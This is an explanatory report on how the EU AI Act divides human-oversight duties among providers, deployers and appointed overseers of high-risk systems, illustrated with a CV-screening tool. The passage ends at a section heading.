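# Human Oversight in the EU AI Act: What Providers, Deployers and Appointed Overseers Each Have to Do

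## The AI Act, high-risk systems and the three oversight roles

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amended and adopted it as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It directly binds companies and public bodies across the EU. It also applies to companies elsewhere if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people in the EU use their systems' output.

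The rules get stricter as the risk rises. *AI Act*, the European Commission's public overview of the law, distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices at the highest level, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Most AI systems pose little or no risk, and the Act sets no rules for them. Some systems raise only transparency problems, so a chatbot's users, for example, must be told that they are dealing with a machine. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems, but these have to meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

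Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. The provider works out the means of oversight, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) finds and supports the people who will oversee it, and those people do the overseeing.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

One route to high-risk status depends on the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I to the Act, which cover goods such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. In July 2026 the legislators narrowed this route. AI that only assists users, optimises performance or adds convenience no longer counts as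 a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A system can also be high-risk because of what it is used for. Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each area count, and the list is closed unless the Commission amends it. Under employment, point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter job applications and evaluate candidates.

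Suppose a company sells a CV-screening tool. The tool compares each application with the job description, gives the candidate a score and ranks the applications. An employer buys it to fill its own vacancies and appoints one of its recruiters to oversee it. The tool doesn't reject anyone by itself. The recruiter sees the ranking and may invite anyone to interview, whatever their score.

The recruiter's discretion does not take the vendor's tool out of the high-risk class, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. On the Commission's reading, classification depends only on whether the system's intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, and having a person in the process does not change that purpose. One of its worked examples is nearly identical to this tool: a system that ranks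 candidates for recruiters who "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement algorithmic recommendations". The Commission treats that system as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. An evaluation only has to appreciably influence the choice of candidate, even if it does not settle who gets the job.

This reading also makes practical sense. If a nominal reviewer could take a system out of the high-risk class, Article 14 would stop applying just when someone ought to check whether the reviewer can do the job.

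Human involvement does matter for one exemption from high-risk status. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt an Annex III system if all it does is perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepare for an assessment. The provider may cite the human role as evidence that the task is that limited, but cannot get the exemption just by adding a requirement for human involvement. In recruitment, the European Commission would exempt software that only converts file formats or sorts degrees into standard categories, but not a tool that produces suitability scores. The CV-screening tool also fails because the exemption never covers systems that profile people, meaning that they process personal data automatically to evaluate personal characteristics, such as the ability to do a job.

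The guidelines are still in draft, and even the final version will not be binding, as the European Commission points out, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law-firm note of 20 November 2026, reports that the consultation closed in July and that the Commission had still not adopted the guidelines. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports a promise to adopt them by the end of the year. Individual examples could still change, but a reversal on human involvement would be surprising, because the point follows closely from the wording of Article 6.

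### Provider and deployer

Article 3 of the Act defines providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces the current text. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether for money or for free. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

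In the example, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The recruiter uses the tool but is neither, because the tool runs under the employer's authority. The Act has no single noun for the recruiter's role, so this report uses "overseer". The job applicants have no part in the oversight.

The provider is the person or company whose name is on the system, whoever wrote the code. *Recital 79 Specification of the provider*, on ai-act-law.eu, is one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs. It says that one specific person or company should take responsibility for putting the system on the market, even if somebody else designed it. The vendor would therefore still be the tool's provider if it had bought its ranking model from a specialist laboratory. An employer that commissioned a tool and ran it under its own name would be both provider and deployer. An employer that put its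 own brand on the vendor's tool would take on a provider's obligations under Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, though the two companies may allocate those obligations differently by contract.

### Why the provider carries so much

The Act's rules for high-risk systems are modelled on EU product safety law. A manufacturer of lifts or toys must show that the product meets the legal requirements before selling it, and sometimes an outside body does the checking. The manufacturer then affixes the CE mark to declare that the product conforms, and remains responsible for it after sale. National authorities monitor the market and can act against products that fall short.

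Almost all of those mechanisms reappear in Article 3 of the AI Act, including conformity assessment, CE marking, harmonised standards, withdrawal and recall. Article 3 defines a market surveillance authority by reference to Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products. The law firm Freshfields similarly observes that the Annex I route ties the classification of AI to existing product risk categories.

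The Act defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating that a system fulfils the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, which include human oversight under Article 14. The provider therefore has to demonstrate in advance that the product itself allows people to oversee it. According to the European Commission, the test applies when the system goes on the market or into service, whether or not anybody is using it yet.

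There are good reasons for this arrangement. Only the provider can change the design. An employer that buys closed software, for example, cannot add a stop function to it. One assessment also serves every buyer in the EU, which supports the Act's first stated purpose of improving the internal market.

But a CV-screening tool differs from a lift, which is dangerous in any building if its brakes are bad. Whether a bad ranking loses someone a job depends on how many applications come in, how much time the recruiter has and what else is in the file, and the vendor sees none of this. Product law deals with uncertain use by requiring the maker to state an intended purpose and to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3 defines as use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The main dispute is whether this is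 enough for human oversight, which depends so much on its setting.

### What oversight is for, and who does what

Under Article 14(2), human oversight should protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights by averting risks to them or keeping those risks as small as possible (European Commission, *Article 14*, official consolidated text). These risks may emerge when people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a foreseeable way, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements".

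That last phrase makes oversight a backstop. The CV-screening tool might, for example, rank women below equally qualified men. The provider should address that risk first, through its risk management, data and testing, and the recruiter should catch what gets through. This is hard, since the faults that survive testing are probably the ones that are hardest to see in a single ranking. The aim is also narrower than general quality control, so Article 14(2) does not cover a tool that only wastes the recruiter's time.

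The work divides as follows.

| Who | Where in the Act | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider (the vendor) | Articles 14 and 16 | Designs the system so that people can oversee it; builds oversight measures in, or specifies them for the deployer to put in place | Before the system goes on the market or into service |
| Deployer (the employer) | Article 26 | Appoints suitable overseers, supports them, and runs the system according to the provider's instructions | From the start of use and throughout it |
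| Overseer (the recruiter) | Articles 14(4) and 26(2) | Monitors the system, interprets its output, and disregards, overrides or stops it where necessary | While the system is in use |

The Act treats the overseer differently from the provider and the deployer. Providers and deployers are "operators", the Act's collective term for those it places obligations on. The term also covers importers, distributors and a few others, but not an employee who oversees a system. For an overseer such as the recruiter, Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable a person to do.

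### When the rules start, and for which systems

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the CV-screening tool, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of a product.

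According to Recital 40 of the Omnibus, the date was moved because technical standards, common specifications and alternative guidance were late, because member states were late in setting up the enforcement authorities, and because keeping the old date would have risked a significant increase in companies' costs. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The rest, including anything that would help a provider with Article 14, were still in development.

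The new dates are fixed. As Legal 500 points out, they do not depend on the standards being ready, so companies should not count on another extension.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market when the rules start only if their design changes significantly after that date. This exemption applies by type and model (Recital 39). If the vendor lawfully sells a single copy of its CV-screening tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model in 2028 and beyond without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it significantly changes the design. The exemption covers operators generally, including the employer. If a system is intended for use by public authorities, however, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. Recruiters in private firms may therefore work for some years with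 screening tools to which the oversight rules do not apply.

The Omnibus also changed the scope of the rules for products, in two ways that affect the division of oversight differently.

The first is a new Article 2(13). For Annex I systems, the Commission may limit specific requirements of the AI Act where the product's own safety law already gives equal or better protection, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. It may limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include Article 14 but not Article 26. For a medical device, the Commission could therefore relax the provider's design requirement, but the hospital's duty to appoint overseers would still apply in full.

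For machinery, the legislators went further and moved the whole sector out of the AI Act's direct reach, citing overlaps between the Act and the Machinery Regulation of 2023. The Commission must now write AI requirements into that regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including human oversight. The list of provisions to carry over does not include Article 26. A machine's manufacturer will therefore still have to make its AI open to oversight, but whether a factory owner must appoint someone to oversee it will depend on other law, such as the rules on safety at work.

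## What the provider must build and specify

The vendor of the CV-screening tool must do most of its work on oversight before any employer uses the tool. It starts by identifying the risks, because it cannot decide what a recruiter should watch for until it knows what can go wrong.

### From risks to oversight measures

Article 9 requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must first remove or reduce each risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Human oversight is one of those controls. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a note from the German electrical engineering association, calls it an external risk control that the provider has to implement and verify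 within its risk management.

The vendor should fix the bias against women mentioned earlier by changing the data or the model, since a recruiter can hardly see it in a single ranking.

Screening software can misread a CV. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such software extracts structured information from the CV, encodes it, scores it against the job description and produces a shortlist. The paper notes that extraction remains difficult because people lay out and phrase their CVs in so many ways. An applicant whose last job sits in an unusual text box may lose points for experience that the software never registered. Better design will make such errors rarer but won't eliminate them. A recruiter who opens the original document can spot one in seconds, so the provider can reasonably leave the remaining risk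 to oversight, as long as the tool draws the recruiter's attention to the doubtful files.

### Who chooses the measures

Article 14(3) allows two types of oversight measure, and the provider may use either or both. Under point (a), the provider identifies a measure and, when technically feasible, builds it into the system. For example, the CV-screening tool could show a warning on every CV that it could not fully read. Under point (b), the provider identifies a measure that is appropriate for the deployer to implement. For the same tool, the provider might specify that a second recruiter reads a random sample of the lowest-ranked applications for each vacancy.

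In both cases the provider must identify the measure before the system goes on the market or into service. *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Act's explanatory paragraph on oversight, has the same rule. Under Article 14, the deployer must implement what the provider has specified. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives the same reading in its guide for companies. An employer can add its own safeguards, and a careful vendor will ask its customers how they hire. But Article 14 does not require the vendor to ask, and it gives the employer no say in choosing the measures.

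The same paragraph requires the measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. So the provider has to fit them to a workplace it may never have seen, based on what Article 9(5) calls the "presumable context". Critics who say the Act splits oversight too strictly start from this wording.

Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, analyse the text that negotiators had agreed by early 2024. They accept the division of oversight duties between provider and deployer because these two parties are best able to ensure oversight at the technical and organisational level. But they see a weakness in it, since a provider that selects the wrong measures or builds them badly directly restricts what the deployer can oversee.

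Article 14(1) requires the system's design, including its interface, to make effective oversight possible. A vendor therefore can't sell a bare ranking engine with a manual that tells recruiters to be careful, even though the Act allows oversight through measures built into the system, measures for the deployer to implement, or both.

### Five abilities the design must support

Article 14(4) lists five things that overseers must be able to do, and the provider must supply the system in a way that makes them possible. Article 14(5) also requires remote biometric identification systems to allow for a check by two people.

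Under point (a), the overseer must be able to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. According to Griesel and Matschak, the Commission originally proposed requiring full understanding, and the Parliament lowered the requirement because hardly anyone can fully understand a partly autonomous system. The recruiter therefore needs to know that the tool compares two texts, that it handles, say, foreign degrees badly, and whether it makes more errors for some groups of applicants than for others, but not how the model encodes a CV. For monitoring, the tool would need an overview of each vacancy that shows how the scores are spread and how many CVs it could not read. A tool that silently gives unreadable CVs low scores does not meet point (a), because the recruiter cannot tell a malfunction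 from a weak candidate.

Under point (b), the overseer must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode that tests how far users trust the system. For example, when training recruiters, the vendor could include fictional applications with plainly wrong scores and then show recruiters how many they caught. The screen could also show the application before the score, so that the recruiter forms a view first. A button that accepts the whole shortlist in one click would be hard to defend, even with a notice beside it telling recruiters to use their own judgement.

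Point (c) concerns correct interpretation of the output and refers to the interpretation tools and methods available. A score of 82 could be a rank among the vacancy's applicants, a measure of similarity between two texts, or a prediction of job performance. A recruiter who mistakes one for another will draw wrong conclusions even if the tool works correctly. The vendor has to state which it is and whether scores can be compared across vacancies. It should also show what in the CV raised or lowered the score. AESIA recommends explanations that use language suited to the user and move from the general to the specific. It also recommends counterfactuals, which show what change would have altered the result.

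A bare number would fail point (c). Griesel and Matschak think an explanation that only a machine can read would probably fail too. They find it unclear whether a provider must use state-of-the-art methods or may keep older ones that still lead to correct interpretations.

This is especially hard for a vendor that builds its tool on another company's language model. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's software and compliance teams, conclude that such a vendor may struggle to get the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance, and that this weakens the deployer's oversight.

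Point (d) requires that the overseer can decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter needs access to every application, preferably also in an order that ignores the scores, and must be able to invite somebody from the bottom of the list. A tool that hides everyone below a cut-off fails this requirement even if it has an override button, because the recruiter can't override results they never see.

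A version that sent rejection emails overnight would be a harder case. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* reproduces an article by the lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło, who reads the options in point (d) as alternatives. If every output had to be reversible, the Act would in effect ban high-risk systems whose outputs cannot be undone, including some medical devices and infrastructure controls. Wojdyło concludes that such systems are lawful if a person can step in beforehand in each case. His example is software that monitors thousands of students during an exam and removes those it catches misbehaving. Someone has to review each removal before it happens, because the student loses the chance to take the exam. An employer can take back a rejection email more easily, at least until it has filled the job. The vendor would still be safer if the tool held the emails until a recruiter released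 them.

Finally, point (e) requires a way to intervene in the system's operation or to interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. Griesel and Matschak illustrate the need for a safe state with software that monitors a patient's vital signs during surgery, where switching it off could be fatal. The Parliament wanted an exception for cases in which human interference would increase the risk, but it was dropped during the negotiations. For the CV-screening tool, a safe stop means that no application is lost, no rejection goes out and the recruiter can finish the selection by hand. The design fails if only the vendor's help desk can halt the tool, or if a stop halfway through leaves some applicants off the list.

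### How much oversight is enough

Under Article 14(1), people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", a word the Act does not define. The best test is the aim in Article 14(2), to prevent or minimise risks. On that reading, a control is effective only if it gives a person a real chance of reducing harm.

Trials with users would test this better than a checklist of the five abilities. The vendor could give recruiters a batch of applications with known scoring errors and count how many errors they correct, with and without the tool's warnings. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that a checklist would be easy to apply but might fall short of the Act's broader goal of reducing risks. It would also be hard to make complete, because someone could always add another requirement, such as a particular skill for the overseer or a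 maximum duration for oversight tasks.

Two other phrases let the provider adjust its measures. Article 14(3) requires the measures to be "commensurate" with risk, autonomy and context, and Article 14(4) requires the system to enable the five abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act does not explain these terms either. Wojdyło, in the In Principle article, takes proportionality to concern the intensity of oversight, so a less risky system might need only periodic checks while a highly autonomous one needs constant monitoring. Appropriateness concerns the fit between a measure and the type of system. If a system's effects are easy to undo, the overseer may not need the option of not using it.

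The CV-screening tool has little autonomy because it does not reject anyone, so the vendor does not need to design it for second-by-second monitoring. But the stakes for applicants are high, so a recruiter has to be able to look into any individual case.

According to Griesel and Matschak, the Parliament wanted a proportionality test in Article 14(1) itself, but the final text put it in the paragraphs on measures. This suggests that a provider may choose lighter measures for a less risky system but that the resulting oversight must still be effective. Griesel and Matschak add that demands will generally be high because Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Wojdyło warns providers against using the word "appropriate" to justify dropping a measure altogether. Where a system's architecture conflicts with Article 14, the architecture should change, even if that makes the system slower.

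Commentators agree that the Act leaves a wide choice of means. Wojdyło compares the Act with three models from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, in which a human takes part in each decision ("in the loop"), monitors an automated process ("on the loop"), or controls the system's use overall ("in command"). Wojdyło concludes that the Act does not generally require a human in the loop and reserves that model for special cases such as remote biometric identification. Griesel and Matschak also find that Article 14 prescribes no specific tools, but they call it "more than questionable" whether such flexible rules suit high-risk systems. They think the legislators missed a chance to set the frequency and scope of human involvement for particular sectors.

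The worry about the lack of specific rules is fair, but such rules would have been difficult to write for systems as different as insulin pumps and CV screeners. Article 14 lets the provider choose the model of oversight, and the employer then has to work with it. This matters more to the dispute over how duties are split between them.

### Instructions, logs and proof

Under Article 13(3)(d), the provider's instructions for use must describe the human oversight measures, including the technical ones that help deployers interpret the output (current text in European Commission, *Article 13*). They must also cover the system's intended purpose, the accuracy deployers can expect, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. When appropriate, they must include the system's performance for specific groups of people. The instructions must be "concise,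 complete, correct and clear".

The instructions carry more legal weight than an ordinary manual, because a measure under Article 14(3)(b) exists only if the provider specifies it. An instruction such as "Recruiters should exercise appropriate oversight" gives an employer nothing to implement. The vendor could instead write that, before closing a vacancy, a recruiter who has not seen the scores reads 20 applications drawn at random from the lower half of the ranking. If more than two of those applicants deserved an interview, the employer stops using the ranking for that vacancy and reports the result to the vendor. With an instruction like that, the employer can work out how many hours to budget and knows what result should concern it.

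Article 12 also requires that the system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These logs help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's post-market monitoring and help the deployer monitor the system in operation. Where relevant, the instructions must describe how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. For the CV-screening tool, useful entries would include the score, the model version, whether the recruiter opened the application and whether they departed from the ranking. If the logs show that recruiters almost never open applications below rank 20, the employer knows that there is little human oversight in practice.

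As VDE points out, Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to include an assessment of the oversight measures, which forms part of the evidence for the conformity assessment. The provider must also register the system in an EU database before selling it, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). The blog advises providers to do the compliance work during development, because assembling the documentation afterwards is harder.

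An independent body assesses some high-risk systems, but under Article 43(2) providers of recruitment tools carry out the assessment themselves, through internal control. The CV vendor therefore judges for itself whether its oversight measures are effective. A market surveillance authority can disagree, but only after the tool is on the market. A vendor that wants more certainty needs a technical standard to follow.

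### Standards and guidance

A harmonised standard offers that certainty. After CEN and CENELEC publish one, the European Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the Act before submitting it for reference in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Once the reference is published, authorities must presume that a system which follows the standard meets the corresponding requirements. For Articles 9 to 15, the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers them, according to a draft of the Commission's standardisation request. Providers don't have to use a harmonised standard, but a provider that doesn't must show by other means that its system complies.

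The coming standard on human oversight is now prEN 18229-3, where "pr" marks a draft. Guides from the past year often name EN 18229-1 instead. AESIA in December 2025 and VDE in February 2026 both gave the title of EN 18229-1 as "Logging, transparency and human oversight", but the drafting committee has since divided the work into parts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May 2026 draft of Part 1, covers only logging. Part 2 covers transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page that tracks the standard. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's entry for Part 3, gives 7 August 2026 as the date of publication and 7 October as the end of the German comment period.

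Part 3 of the draft standard EN 18229 is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and it is not specific to any sector, according to the British standards body BSI's page *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN's published table of contents lists three categories of measure: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other clauses cover how quickly a person must react, overload, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. The draft also covers conditions for measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, limits on residual risk, and testing for automation bias.

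The draft standard has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for the transition to a safe state. If the final standard required all of these functions in every system, it would be stricter than Wojdyło's reading of point (d). But a standard for every sector is unlikely to specify how many applications a recruiter can properly review in an hour. Griesel and Matschak already doubted that one standard could serve so many different systems.

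The draft can still change, though perhaps less than usual. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure for AI standards that lets the bodies skip the formal vote if the public enquiry on a draft ends positively. They then address the comments only in the next version. If Part 3 takes this route, objections from autumn 2026 may not affect its first edition.

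CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it became a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. If that last stage also takes about three months for Part 3, it would be complete before the rules start in December 2027, provided the two bodies finish the text by the summer. The schedule for logging may be tighter, because Part 1 relies on another unfinished standard, for which iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives a publication date of June 2027.

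Most vendors will probably follow the standard, so the people who write it will largely decide what effective oversight means in practice. Griesel and Matschak criticise the absence of consumer organisations from this private standard-setting. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

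Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 do not meet this requirement because they cover only classification, as datalawgy points out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

For now, a provider can work from the Act and its recitals, with the draft of Part 3 as the best indication of what the standard will require. AESIA's guide has the most concrete suggestions, but it is not binding and its December 2025 edition predates the Omnibus. For recruitment tools, Punzi and colleagues have turned Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist with guiding questions. ISO/IEC DIS 42105 is a draft international guidance document on human oversight, and DIN's *Information technology* (2025) invited comments on it until February 2026. None of these creates a presumption of conformity. If an authority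 questions the CV-screening tool in 2028 and no harmonised standard covers oversight by then, the vendor will need its own evidence that a recruiter could oversee the tool effectively.

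## What the deployer must organise

The vendor's oversight measures protect applicants only if the employer puts them into practice. Article 26 sets out the employer's duties. Its first four paragraphs cover the instructions for use, the people who oversee the system, the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and the input data. The Omnibus did not change these paragraphs, so the European Commission's *Article 26* still shows the 2024 wording.

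These duties fall only on a deployer, though several companies may take part in filling a vacancy. The Commission's guidelines of 12 November 2026 describe the deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use the system and for "the manner of the actual use", according to *Label Me This* (2026), a note by the law firm Jones Walker. Technical control isn't necessary. The guidelines concern the labelling of AI-generated content, but the Act has only one definition of a deployer. Under the Commission's description, an employer that chooses the screening software or sets the cut-off score is probably a deployer. If an employer leaves recruitment to an agency and has no say in whether the agency uses such software, the employer is probably not a deployer, and the agency has to appoint the overseers.

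### Following the instructions for use

Under Article 26(1), deployers must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions. The employer has to set up its hiring so that recruiters follow the manual, which takes more than handing them a copy. If the manual rules out the tool for apprenticeships, for instance, the employer could block those vacancies in the software and put one person in charge of approving new uses.

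The sampling rule in the vendor's instructions would take more effort. If reading an application carefully takes six minutes, the 20 low-ranked applications take two hours per vacancy, or 120 hours a year for an employer with 60 vacancies. The employer has to set aside those hours and hide the scores from the person reading, so a firm with a single recruiter needs a second person.

Article 26(3) leaves a deployer free to arrange its staff, time and budget "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". An employer could therefore choose a hiring manager or an outside contractor as the second reader, and have them work through the samples once a week.

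The same paragraph preserves the deployer's other duties under EU and national law, so an employer that follows the vendor's manual must still comply with data protection and discrimination law. Article 26 also requires the employer to tell applicants that it is using the tool. If existing staff can apply for the job, the employer must inform them and their representatives before using it.

Article 26(1) also refers to the duty to keep the system's logs. The employer must keep those under its control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The logs can show whether anyone opened the low-ranked applications, so they are also the employer's best evidence that it followed the instructions.

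### Choosing and equipping the overseers

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act defines none of these terms. What is "necessary" can sensibly be judged by the overseer's task, which is to exercise the five abilities in Article 14(4) and carry out any oversight measures in the instructions for use.

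To be competent in this case, the overseer has to be able to judge applications and know where the tool goes wrong. A software administrator who has never hired anyone lacks the experience to judge applications. An experienced recruiter who takes a similarity score of 82 for a prediction of job performance needs training on this particular tool, because a general course on AI wouldn't teach the recruiter that it handles foreign degrees badly.

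Authority means that the recruiter can invite somebody from the bottom of the list without first having to persuade anyone. The Act refers to "persons" in the plural, so the employer may divide the powers. A recruiter might override individual scores while the head of recruitment decides whether to stop the tool, as long as the recruiter can reach that person quickly. Informal pressure also matters, because most recruiters will learn to follow the ranking if they have to justify every departure from it but not their decisions to follow it.

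Support is the vaguest of the four. It should include access to the original applications, somebody to call when the scores look odd and, above all, time. An employer that gives one recruiter four hours to review 400 applications allows 36 seconds for each, which is hard to describe as the necessary support, however good the recruiter is.

Still, the Act sets no ratio of overseers to cases, no minimum time and no frequency of checks. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, criticise the requirement as "relatively high level" and find the light touch odd because deployers are closest to what the system does in the world. They have a point, because an authority could easily act against an employer that appointed nobody, or an untrained temp, but would find it much harder to act against one that appointed a good recruiter and gave them slightly too much work.

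### AI literacy after the Omnibus

Article 4 imposes a separate duty that covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, roughly the skills to make informed decisions about AI. Since July 2026 they have instead had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. These measures must take account of the staff's and operators' existing knowledge, the context of use and the people affected. Under the amended article, providers and deployers do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

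The European Parliament and Council explain the change in Recital 8 of the Omnibus. Businesses had reported that a strict duty did not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and data suggested that it created an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on applying the Act, must adopt recommendations.

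The Omnibus rewrote Article 4 but did not postpone it, so an employer that uses the CV-screening tool today already has to make some effort to train its recruiters. From December 2027 the employer will also have to meet Article 26(2), unless the exemption for older systems covers its tool.

The new sentence in Article 4 does not limit the duty in Article 26(2), because it concerns only "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4. The Omnibus left Article 26(2) unchanged, and its Recital 2 describes the amendments as simplification without a lower level of protection. Article 4 requires an effort on behalf of everyone who works with AI, whereas Article 26(2) restricts who may act as an overseer. An employer that trains a recruiter who still misreads the scores has complied with Article 4 but is not allowed to put that recruiter in charge of oversight.

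Course attendance records will therefore help with Article 4 but are weak evidence under Article 26(2). The vendor's exercise with wrongly scored fictional applications would be better evidence if each recruiter had to pass it before becoming an overseer.

### Input data under the employer's control

Article 26(4) requires the employer to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the system's intended purpose, "to the extent the deployer exercises control" over that data. The employer controls the job description and which applications go in, but not the vendor's training data or how applicants write their CVs. If a manager pastes in last year's job description with a requirement that no longer applies, the tool will rank people on the wrong basis. If the vendor designed the tool for office jobs and CVs in English, an employer that uses it for warehouse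 applications in Polish probably breaches both Article 26(4) and Article 26(1).

Representativeness, unlike relevance, makes sense only for a set of data. It would matter if the tool let the employer upload the CVs of its most successful staff as a model for new applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that gave lower rankings to CVs mentioning women's activities, a pattern that came from historical hiring data. That fault arose in the system's development, but an employer that uploaded the CVs of a mostly male workforce could introduce the same bias into a sound product, and Article 26(4) would make that the employer's responsibility.

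How often the employer has to check is less clear. Gardhouse and colleagues read the requirement as apparently static, meaning the employer meets it when it starts using the system, though they see some room for a more dynamic interpretation. For a job description, the dynamic reading adds almost no work, because somebody has to supply a new one for each vacancy anyway.

### How the duty arose

The Commission's 2021 proposal required much less of deployers, which it called "users". In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) found that "somewhat strangely" it placed no direct duty of human oversight on them. Users only had to follow the instruction manual. If a provider willing to take regulatory risks wrote a lax manual, the user would not be liable for the resulting lax oversight.

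An earlier draft, dated January 2021 and later leaked, went further. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, it required providers to specify organisational measures and users to follow them, including measures to ensure that overseers could decide against using the system or its output without fear of negative consequences. The published proposal dropped this and stressed the user's discretion instead. It mentioned competence, training and authority only in a recital, which imposes no duties.

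The European Parliament tried to fill the gap with its amendments of June 2023, and part of what it wanted survived the negotiations.

| | Commission proposal, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Use the system in accordance with them | Take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure such use | Same as Parliament's version |
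| Overseers | No duty in the articles | Competent, properly qualified and trained, with the necessary resources | Necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Carrying out oversight | Discretion in organising resources to implement the provider's measures | Explicit duty to implement human oversight, to the extent that the deployer controls the system | Freedom to organise resources to implement the provider's measures; no separate explicit duty |
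| Input data under the deployer's control | Relevant | Relevant and sufficiently representative | Same as Parliament's version |

The main gain was Article 26(2), which moved competence, training and authority from a recital into a binding article and added a requirement for support. Article 26 did not restore the protection against negative consequences, although an employer that penalised recruiters for overriding the tool would struggle to show that it had given them authority. Parliament's explicit duty to "implement human oversight" also disappeared, which matters for a dispute about what Article 26 now requires.

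### Do the vendor's measures bind the employer?

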